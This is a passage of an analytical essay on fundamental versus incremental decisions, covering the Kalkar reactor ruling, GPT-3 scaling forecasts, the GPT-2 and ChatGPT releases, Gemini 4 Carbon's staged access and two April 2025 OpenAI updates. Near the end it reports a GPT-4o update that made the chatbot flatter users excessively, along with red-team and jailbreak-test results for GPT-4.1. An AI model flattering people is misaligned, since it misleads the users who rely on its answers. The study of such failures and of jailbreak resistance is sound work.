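Marth blames the state government for the failure, as the federal research ministry did at the time. He also summarises the work of Otto Keck, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the project. Keck thought the planners had made an earlier mistake by badly underestimating the world's uranium reserves and therefore moving from research to large plants too soon. He estimated that Germany would hardly need breeders before the mid-twenty-first century. If he was right, a permit in 1986 would have given the country a working reactor it did not need.

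### Whether the court was wrong

The judges applied the word "fundamental" to nuclear energy as a whole, which supplied about a third of West Germany's electricity by the late 1980s. They may therefore not have exaggerated, even though the Kalkar reactor never produced any electricity and can hardly have changed the nation's living conditions. In 2002 parliament decided by statute to give up nuclear energy. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) called that choice a "fundamental decision" too, and described how parliament had tightened it in 2011.

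The classification depended on what was at stake when parliament allowed nuclear energy, so it could still have been right even if every German reactor had failed. The judges would have been wrong if the stakes had been small all along, for example if no conceivable accident could have hurt anyone outside the plant.

The court's view of the Kalkar reactor as mere preparation is more open to criticism. The court was right that the prototype would not commit Germany to breeders, since the country abandoned it and built no commercial ones. However, the judges had expected experience with the prototype to inform a larger decision in the 1990s, and Germany never gained that experience.

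The judges also paid little attention to how a prototype can become hard to abandon. When a new federal government reviewed the project after taking office in October 1982, it concluded that construction was so far advanced that the only options were to finish the reactor or scrap it, and it chose to finish it. The court was ruling on parliament's powers and had no reason to ask whether the reactor was good value. But for a department deciding what to study, the cost alone would have justified a broad review before construction began. The Bundestag ordered one in December 1978, when construction was already in its sixth year.

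## OpenAI's decision to scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3

The German judges saw the Kalkar reactor as an experiment that would inform a larger decision later. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI ran a similar experiment, and this one produced results. It used the design of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, to build GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI's researchers could forecast one effect of the extra size quite accurately, but they knew much less about the effects by which anyone could have judged how important the decision was.

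### What scaling a language model means

A language model predicts how a text will continue. It gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text get higher probabilities. Scaling up a model means using more parameters, text and computation.

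| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Tens | Several thousand |

The figures for text come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3. The figures for computation come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for one day. The design of the model hardly changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

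### The forecast

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported how prediction error changes with scale. It measured error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a 10 per cent chance has an error of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20 per cent has an error of 1.6.

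They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. If a model has *N* parameters, plenty of text and enough training, its error *L* is close to

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

where *N*c is a constant of about 88 trillion. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the error by about 5 per cent. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, so the formula predicts a fall of 30 per cent, from 2.3 to 1.6. On a geometric average, the larger model should give the correct token about twice the probability.

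That probably overestimates the improvement, because OpenAI did not train GPT-3 for as long as the formula assumes. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a very large model and stop early. They fitted another formula for that case, in which error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.050. With a hundred times more computation, the predicted fall in error is about 21 per cent.

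The forecast could also have failed altogether. Two of the formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, so Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to break down by that scale. Their estimate of the scale was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and GPT-3 fell within that range. But Brown and colleagues found only small deviations from the trend.

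People can't work out from a lower average error whether a model can add two numbers or write a convincing news story. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared it to economic growth, which can be measured without identifying the particular inventions behind it. Their formulas also didn't cover who would use the model or how rival companies would respond.

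### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI mainly tested GPT-3 "few-shot", which meant showing the model worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem, and letting it continue the text without changing its parameters. Earlier systems had usually needed thousands of examples and separate training for each task.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, best specially trained system |
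| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Analogies from the SAT college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0, best specially trained system |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |

The arithmetic results would have been hard to predict from the smaller models. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80.2 per cent of the time, but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored below 10 per cent on every other kind of problem. Memorisation doesn't explain much of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

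Brown and colleagues also asked Americans to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. The participants were right 86 per cent of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model and 52 per cent of the time when it was GPT-3, which is barely better than chance.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) responded to results like the arithmetic scores by calling an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It listed dozens of examples and argued that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating from smaller models' results. One was Word in Context, the test on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3 might have failed because it was designed to read text in one direction only. Google's PaLM, with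 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a major change to that design. So even after seeing GPT-3's results, its developers underestimated what more scale would do.

If Wei and colleagues were right, a developer deciding whether to scale up could not know which abilities scaling would create. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in ability mostly come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 per cent to 17 per cent to 59 per cent. On a small test, a model with a *p* of 0.5 may appear unable to do the task at all.

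"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and models of the GPT-3 family. Counting the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer turned the jump into a gradual slope. When the scoring stayed strict but the test included many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

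This explains a lot, but probably not everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's prediction error falls below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. The textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

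The dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly matters less for telling fundamental decisions from incremental ones than it seems to. A bookkeeper can't use a total with only four of its five digits right, so for her the ability to add did arrive suddenly, even if the underlying probabilities improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues offer forecasters some hope, because a finer measure may reveal progress in small models before that progress is useful. But a forecaster has to think of a task before she can measure progress on it, and Wei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do from a few examples.

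### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Forecasts of a model's performance on a task someone has already chosen have become much better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a formula that predicts a model's test score from its training budget, without first estimating its prediction error. The paper supports the formula with 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters, using twelve popular tests.

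One kind of formula may not fit every task, since some scores rise with scale, some level off and some get worse. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore trained a neural network to predict how scores would continue to change. Its forecasts for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula.

Neither approach helps much when the small models all score close to zero, as they did on most of GPT-3's arithmetic. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), from Stanford University, adds hints that make each problem easier, so that even weak models get some right. The researchers then measure how scores rise with more hints and with more computation. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of a larger model's computation, they forecast the larger model's score on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points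 of the actual 25.9 per cent. The usual method's forecast was 13 points too low. The larger model had used about a third as much computation as GPT-3, so a method like this might have let OpenAI forecast GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020, if anyone had thought to try.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the link between prediction error and ability "is not always predictable or even monotonic", although models with the same error tend to have similar abilities if they learned from the same mixture of text. Developers also train models further after initial training, so models that used similar amounts of computation in the first stage can differ widely, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. This is a practical problem for developers whose policies allow further scaling only if safeguards are in place.

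A trend across many tests can also mislead forecasters. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score among ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the top score has since risen by about 14 points a year. Extending the old trend from the first reasoning model, which scored 137, would have given a top score of about 147 in June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.

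The faster trend then proved too slow. Extending it gave a score of roughly 167 by November 2026, but the Globaia dashboard lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 that month, about half a year ahead of the trend. The exact margin is uncertain because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new models and tests. GPT-4, for example, has 126 points in one version and 122 in a later one.

### What people said at the time

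OpenAI's researchers expected scale to matter. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". In their May 2020 paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues credited Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant model would bring further gains. They called Ilya Sutskever an early advocate of scaling and said that Dario Amodei designed and led the research. They also acknowledged that other researchers thought adding ever more hardware and data was the wrong path, but replied that this approach was "still promising".

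The January statement is better evidence than the May list of credits, because by May the authors knew that the project had worked, and a list of credits would not mention any colleagues who had expected it to fail. Even then, the authors thought that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits, and they suggested adding other methods, such as learning from human judgements.

Outsiders were more surprised. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, himself included, had not expected such an increase in size to keep bringing improvements. Participants in the workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from greater size and more data. One of them compared the work to a large particle accelerator experiment.

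In a 2019 email quoted by the software consultancy Tag1, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told his superiors that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the approach. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and later supplied the computers for GPT-3.

Later accounts are more dramatic. According to Tag1, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled years afterwards that Bill Gates had told him he would burn the billion dollars. A profile in Big Technology reports that some people regard Amodei as a visionary who pioneered GPT-3. ChinaTalk imagines a grant application for $1 billion to train a very large neural network, with no major theoretical advance in prospect, and says it would have been "dead on arrival". These accounts may all be fair, but they come from people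 who knew how the decision had turned out, and such knowledge can distort memory, as it did for Fischhoff's students.

### GPT-3 and Stargate by the five signs

The signs drawn from Hogwood and Gunn's checklist can be applied to GPT-3 using only what OpenAI knew in early 2020. They can also be applied to a much larger commitment to scale. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a company that would build data centres for it in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) sets out a plan to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately.

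| Sign | GPT-3, early 2020 | Stargate, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of departure | Ten times the largest earlier model of its type, but nearly the same design | Far more money than any earlier AI project |
| Dependence of later choices | OpenAI's next models, and how much money and computing it would need | Sites, power supplies, chip orders and financing |
| Cost of reversal | The training cost was unrecoverable, but OpenAI could stop afterwards | High once there are buildings and long contracts |
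| Number affected | Unclear | Unclear, apart from builders and neighbours |
| Indivisibility | Low, since smaller models also worked | Low, since builders can add one site at a time |

GPT-3 is a mixed case. Anyone who looked for a new idea would have called it incremental. The price was not enormous either. The cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that renting the computing for one training run would cost about $4.6 million. But Brown and colleagues explain that they could not afford to train the model again after a programming error left some test questions in the training text.

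The best reason for a broad review was that OpenAI's later decisions depended on how GPT-3 turned out. If it worked, OpenAI would have to find far more money and computing power for its successors, and if it failed, the company would need another plan. Its managers could see this before training began. GPT-3 might still count as incremental under Etzioni's definition, because it prepared for the larger decision to stake the company's future on scaling. That would be a good reason to examine it closely, since it is hard to reject the next step after a prototype succeeds.

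Someone outside OpenAI had much less to go on. The company's researchers found misuse difficult to anticipate because people adapt models to purposes their makers never considered. They monitored online forums where fraud and disinformation were common topics, and found little experimentation with language models since the excitement over GPT-2. Within two years, though, OpenAI's rivals had trained large models of their own, including Google's PaLM and a 280-billion-parameter model from its sister company DeepMind. A government ministry choosing three of its forty matters in early 2020 could reasonably have left GPT-3 out, and would have missed the start of the competition between these companies.

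Stargate is easier to classify as a fundamental decision. Its planned budget is about 100,000 times Lambda's estimate of GPT-3's training cost, though data centres serve many models and users. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the "most important project of this era", and she thought it was arguably the technology industry's biggest gamble ever. Even without those opinions, an official could see that plans for electricity, chips and borrowing would depend on it.

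She would still have had to separate the commitment from the announcement, as with Project Independence. In January 2025 the $500 billion was an intention, and she could have asked to see the contracts for the first $100 billion. She could also have recorded the promises. Just Security quotes President Trump's claim that Stargate would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately", which can be checked. The promise of "massive economic benefit for the entire world" in OpenAI's announcement is much harder to check, and she could not have learned much from the sums invested about what people will do with the models that the data centres make possible.

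## The releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT

After training a model, a developer must decide who may use it and on what terms. OpenAI treated the release of GPT-2 in 2019 as momentous and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 as minor. GPT-2 then did little visible harm, while ChatGPT reached about 100 million people within two months. The same company made both judgments, and its staff wrote down many of their reasons at the time.

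### Nine months to release one model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the full model. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It instead released a version less than a tenth of the size. GPT-2 was "a direct scale-up" of an earlier model, so the method was not new. OpenAI was worried by the quality of the output, which it considered close to human writing and coherent over a page or more.

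OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted "staged release" for GPT-2 only in May, when it published the next larger version. It had not begun with a plan for gradual release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe four stages and what the company learned between them.

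| Released in 2019 | Parameters | How often readers found its fake news credible |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | About 66% |
| August | 774 million | About 75% |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75% |

The credibility figures come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who gave the models the opening paragraphs of a *New York Times* story to continue. They showed readers only the best three or four of every 20 attempts, so the figures are closer to what a propagandist with an editor could achieve than to typical output. Readers rated the articles from the two largest models about as credible as the real one. When Kreps and McCain repeated the work without hand-picking samples, they found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions. Many readers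 noticed mistakes but explained them away.

These results suggested that the last stage would add little danger beyond the previous one. Staging a release by size depends on predicting how a larger model will behave from how a smaller one does. Such predictions would have been less reliable for abilities such as GPT-3's arithmetic.

### Looking for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible abusers into three groups: amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They watched online forums for signs of the first two. After the publicity in February, some people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers found nobody writing code to misuse the model. They admitted that they could not observe the well-funded groups by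 watching forums, so their findings were reassuring only about the people least able to do serious damage.

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise the model's writing. On an even mixture of human and machine text, a simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version but only 74 per cent for the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI made by further training another language model, reached about 95 per cent on the largest.

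When machine-written text is rare, a detector with 95 per cent accuracy produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000. A detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind flags 9,500 GPT-2 posts and 49,500 human ones, so only 16 per cent of the flagged posts are GPT-2's. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, 91 per cent would be. In its August update, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need accuracy between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. The diplomatic cables posed the same problem because the cases worth finding were rare.

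A weaker detector can still help if it rarely flags human writing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who trained GPT-2 on extremist texts, found that one existing detector missed most of the generated texts but almost never mislabelled human-written ones. If such a detector flags even one or two posts in a hundred from a single network, investigators have reason to suspect the rest.

### A false alarm about the model

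Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its work. Others pointed out that withholding the model mainly hurt university researchers, who could not afford to train their own, whereas a government that wanted to spread disinformation could. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, argued that releasing such models would help defenders, because GROVER was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since its best detector of GPT-2's output was a different kind of model.

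The delay also offered less protection as others caught up. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, and Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), which announced the final release on 5 November, acknowledges that larger models had come out since August. The company kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

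The warning was almost certainly a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. The delay cannot explain the lack of misuse, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019 onward, and OpenAI's later checks for the GPT-3 paper still found little experimentation with misuse.

The decision is easier to defend as a precaution. Other researchers waited nine months for the full model, and OpenAI lost some goodwill. If the company had published at once and been wrong, it could not have taken the model back. A modest chance of a large and irreversible harm can justify a delay with minor drawbacks, as in the earlier screening calculation. The critics' best reply is that a delay prevents only the harm that would have occurred before somebody else published a similar model, and OpenAI had conceded in February that this period might be short.

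The decision also changed how other developers behaved. Solaiman and colleagues report that the makers of GROVER adopted a similar approach, and that the company Hugging Face held back some of its models. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, and did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025. It also had a commercial reason to withhold them, since it was selling access. But the choice about GPT-2 set a direction for later publication decisions, which makes it fundamental in Etzioni's sense even though the model was fairly harmless. OpenAI's staff had said in February that the field would eventually have to settle its publication norms, so this part of their judgement did not depend on hindsight.

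### Why ChatGPT's makers expected little

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback from users. It had adjusted a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI had already used the method for InstructGPT, released in January 2022. For ChatGPT it added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides.

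Four of ChatGPT's makers explained their low expectations to Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike noted that customers had had access to the same basic models through OpenAI's programming interface for almost a year. John Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests but was easier to use. Liam Fedus thought the odds were poor because so many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed. He added, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." He meant an advance in ability, not a fundamental decision in Etzioni's sense.

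The team applied similar reasoning to safety. Staff and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and trusted users got early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the unwanted answers they found were all things GPT-3.5 also produced. Schulman recalled that the team thought it acceptable to release ChatGPT as long as it was more factual and safer than models already in use, and limited tests suggested it was.

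Evidence from the time mostly supports these accounts of low expectations, though people may exaggerate how little they expected after a surprising success. The launch announcement called ChatGPT "the latest step" in a series of releases. VentureBeat described it that day as an "early demo" in a story that also covered another new GPT-3.5 model and rumours about GPT-4. An article in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2023), reports that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. According to one employee, colleagues bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

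Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have seen more in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes him on launch day calling language interfaces "probably the next best thing" until people can connect computers to their brains. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of another *Atlantic* article, reports that some employees feared the company was rushing out an unfinished product, and that Altman went ahead partly because he hoped to beat a competitor. His hurry suggests he thought the launch might matter.

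### A million users in five days

ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. The highest bet had been 100,000 within a week. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that GPT-3 took two years to reach a million users, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million within two months and had 1.6 billion visits in March 2023. Traffic from Japan crashed ChatGPT's servers on the first night, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

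Observers who judged ChatGPT by its abilities remained unenthusiastic. About a week after the launch, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reported the million sign-ups under a headline about weaknesses that ChatGPT shared with other language models. In January Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough far ahead of others' work, and Fortune (2023) found that researchers generally agreed with him.

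In early February 2023, competitors responded to ChatGPT's popularity. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft announced one for its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google had already built a conversational model, LaMDA, but had been slow to offer it to the public. Chatbots soon became the main way people used language models, so many later decisions, at OpenAI and elsewhere, followed from ChatGPT's launch.

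### Signs that were available in November 2022

OpenAI was right that ChatGPT was an incremental change in ability, but it was a much larger change in how many people could use a language model and how easily. It is harder to say whether anyone could have used those two signs beforehand, or whether they stand out only because ChatGPT succeeded.

When OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2 in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, it listed ease of use among the factors it had considered. Solaiman and colleagues predicted that better tools would "broaden the number of actors who can use language models". They compared this with an app that let unskilled people make fake videos, which had once taken expertise, and warned that the timing would be hard to predict. These passages were written before ChatGPT's release, so its success can't have influenced them.

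In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised "an accessible interface". Anyone with a free account and a web browser could use ChatGPT, and early testers had liked it. OpenAI also had a recent precedent in its image generator, DALL-E 2, which had attracted more than 1.5 million users by that September.

But several earlier language models had also been easy to use, and they had changed little. In 2019 a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone type a sentence and see GPT-2 continue it. From November 2021 people could sign up and try GPT-3 on a web page. Meta put a scientific language model, Galactica, online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the demonstration after three days because it invented facts and references. Someone who judged every free, simple interface to a language model to be fundamental would have been wrong several times before being right about ChatGPT.

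Later comparisons tend to leave these out. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, likens the chatbot to the iPod and to Netscape Navigator, which introduced most people to the internet in 1994. Both comparisons are apt, but Kahn chose them knowing that ChatGPT had succeeded. An analyst in November 2022 would also have had to consider the web browsers and music players that hardly anyone remembers. Knowing the outcome makes the relevant facts seem more important, as it did for Fischhoff's students.

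Ease of use was therefore a weak sign. It could not have shown that ChatGPT would succeed, but it might have justified a closer look, which did not require predicting success. Besides guessing how many people would use ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff could have asked what would happen if far more did than they expected, since only server capacity limited the number.

The answer changes the safety assessment. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains seriously harmful advice. If 100,000 people have one conversation each, about ten receive such advice, but with 100 million people the number rises to about 10,000. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers with those of earlier models, which shows whether the rate of harm has risen but doesn't account for the number of conversations. Agarwal told Heaven that the chatbot's popularity had made problems OpenAI already knew about "bubble up and become critical".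 Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's political leanings.

A broader review might have taken only a few weeks' work and a message to the safety staff who missed the launch. It might have revealed the political bias and prompted a warning to schools, some of which banned ChatGPT within weeks. Reviewers would have been less likely to predict the race between OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which was probably the more important effect. Leike doubted that anyone can foresee much before real people use a system.

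### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge had described this predicament long before. A new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars off its streets, but few residents could have imagined the suburbs, traffic and smog that cars would bring. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

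In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. If such a decision is mistaken, people find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little harm in the meantime, and they can undo it at little expense. In his case studies, he traced how competition, long lead times and large scale make mature technologies inflexible.

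Collingridge's advice resembles Lindblom's, and Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* includes incrementalism among the themes of its review of his work. The advice also makes decisions easier to sort. An official can ask how soon she would notice a mistake and how hard it would be to reverse, without having to know whether the decision will turn out to be fundamental. Both answers are easier to estimate than a technology's effects on society.

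The advice has limits. Some projects, such as a Moon landing, have no easily corrected version. A series of easily reversed steps can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse, which was part of Etzioni's complaint about incrementalism. After two months, OpenAI could hardly have turned away all of ChatGPT's new users, though it could easily have turned away any one of them.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

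Collingridge's test distinguishes between two ways of releasing a model. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it text over the internet. The developer can see what they ask, limit what they do, change the model quickly or switch it off. With published weights, the developer releases a file of the trained model's parameters. Anyone who downloads it can run, alter and share the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

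The difference makes OpenAI's two choices look more reasonable. Each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible, so it made sense to begin with the smallest model and wait. ChatGPT was a hosted service, so OpenAI could study the worst answers users found and train later versions to avoid them. It could also have closed the service, as Microsoft closed its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into posting offensive messages.

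Hosted access protects a developer only while it controls the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

Even when a hosted service is secure, its developer can change or withdraw only the service itself, not its wider effects. If OpenAI had closed ChatGPT in March 2023, Bard and Bing would have continued, and everyone would still have known that the public wanted chatbots. Published weights also have advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and businesses that depend on it need not worry that it will change or disappear. Collingridge would count the developer's loss of control against this form of release, but these users want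 it for that reason.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Developers now often stage access by who may use a model instead of by its size. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as the company's strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity. A model that can find and repair security flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. Google therefore gave it first to selected defenders and promised a wider release "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and improving the safeguards, according to Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Google was also taking part in the American government's voluntary testing of models before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

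Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the rules for these early users, who include governments, hospitals and telephone companies. Google checks each applicant's background. Organisations it admits may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share or resell it. They may use it for risky tasks such as analysing malicious software, but only for defence or research.

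The second stage began on 10 November. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google opened the model to businesses, to paying developers, and to subscribers on a plan that costs at least $100 a month in the United States. Google did not say when subscribers on cheaper plans would get access. Some AI companies are debating whether to release their strongest models at all.

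Google had classified Carbon by its ability to find and exploit security flaws, which the company could check beforehand. Because the model stayed on Google's computers, the company could also have stopped at the first stage or returned to it. In these respects, the release closely followed Collingridge's advice.

Google waited 13 days between the two stages, as long as it had with the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, which security partners received on 30 September and the public on 13 October. With only two cases this may be a coincidence, but it looks more like a timetable than a response to what the early users found. Thirteen days may be enough to give defenders a head start and fix some faults in the safeguards, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A few hundred security specialists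 are also a poor guide to what millions of other people will do with a model, and ChatGPT's most important effects came from its use by the general public.

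## Two OpenAI model updates of April 2025 and the legal tests for a changed model

A company that hosts its model can change it at any time, so launching a chatbot is only the first of many release decisions. Most of the later ones concern updates, and no developer could review every update as thoroughly as a new product. In April 2025 OpenAI treated two changes as routine. It released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, and it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, expecting the change to be fairly subtle. The GPT-4o update made the chatbot flatter people so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

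### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers. The company normally released a major model with a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards, but it published none for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

AI companies use "frontier" for the most capable models of the day. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would report on significant new models, but only those more powerful overall than any already released. GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models, so the company was keeping the promise as written. A sensible argument for the distinction is that a weaker model probably adds little danger if its developer has already tested a stronger model of the same kind, for example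 for help with biological weapons, and judged it safe to release.

The critics replied that GPT-4.1 was still a big improvement on what most developers were using. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on a test of repairing real software. In OpenAI's comparison, paid graders preferred the websites GPT-4.1 built to GPT-4o's 80 per cent of the time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main way of showing what safety testing a developer has done. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the company tested for a problem and found nothing or didn't test for it at all.

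SplxAI, an outside firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran about 1,000 simulated cases that April and reported that GPT-4.1 went off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o did.

OpenAI published safety scores for GPT-4.1 in mid-May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. The scores appeared on a new web page that covered several models, and were much briefer than a system card. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, the model scored 0.96 out of 1 at resisting human-written "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. On StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance, it scored 0.23, behind the smaller GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's head of safety systems wrote that GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on the company's standard safety tests.

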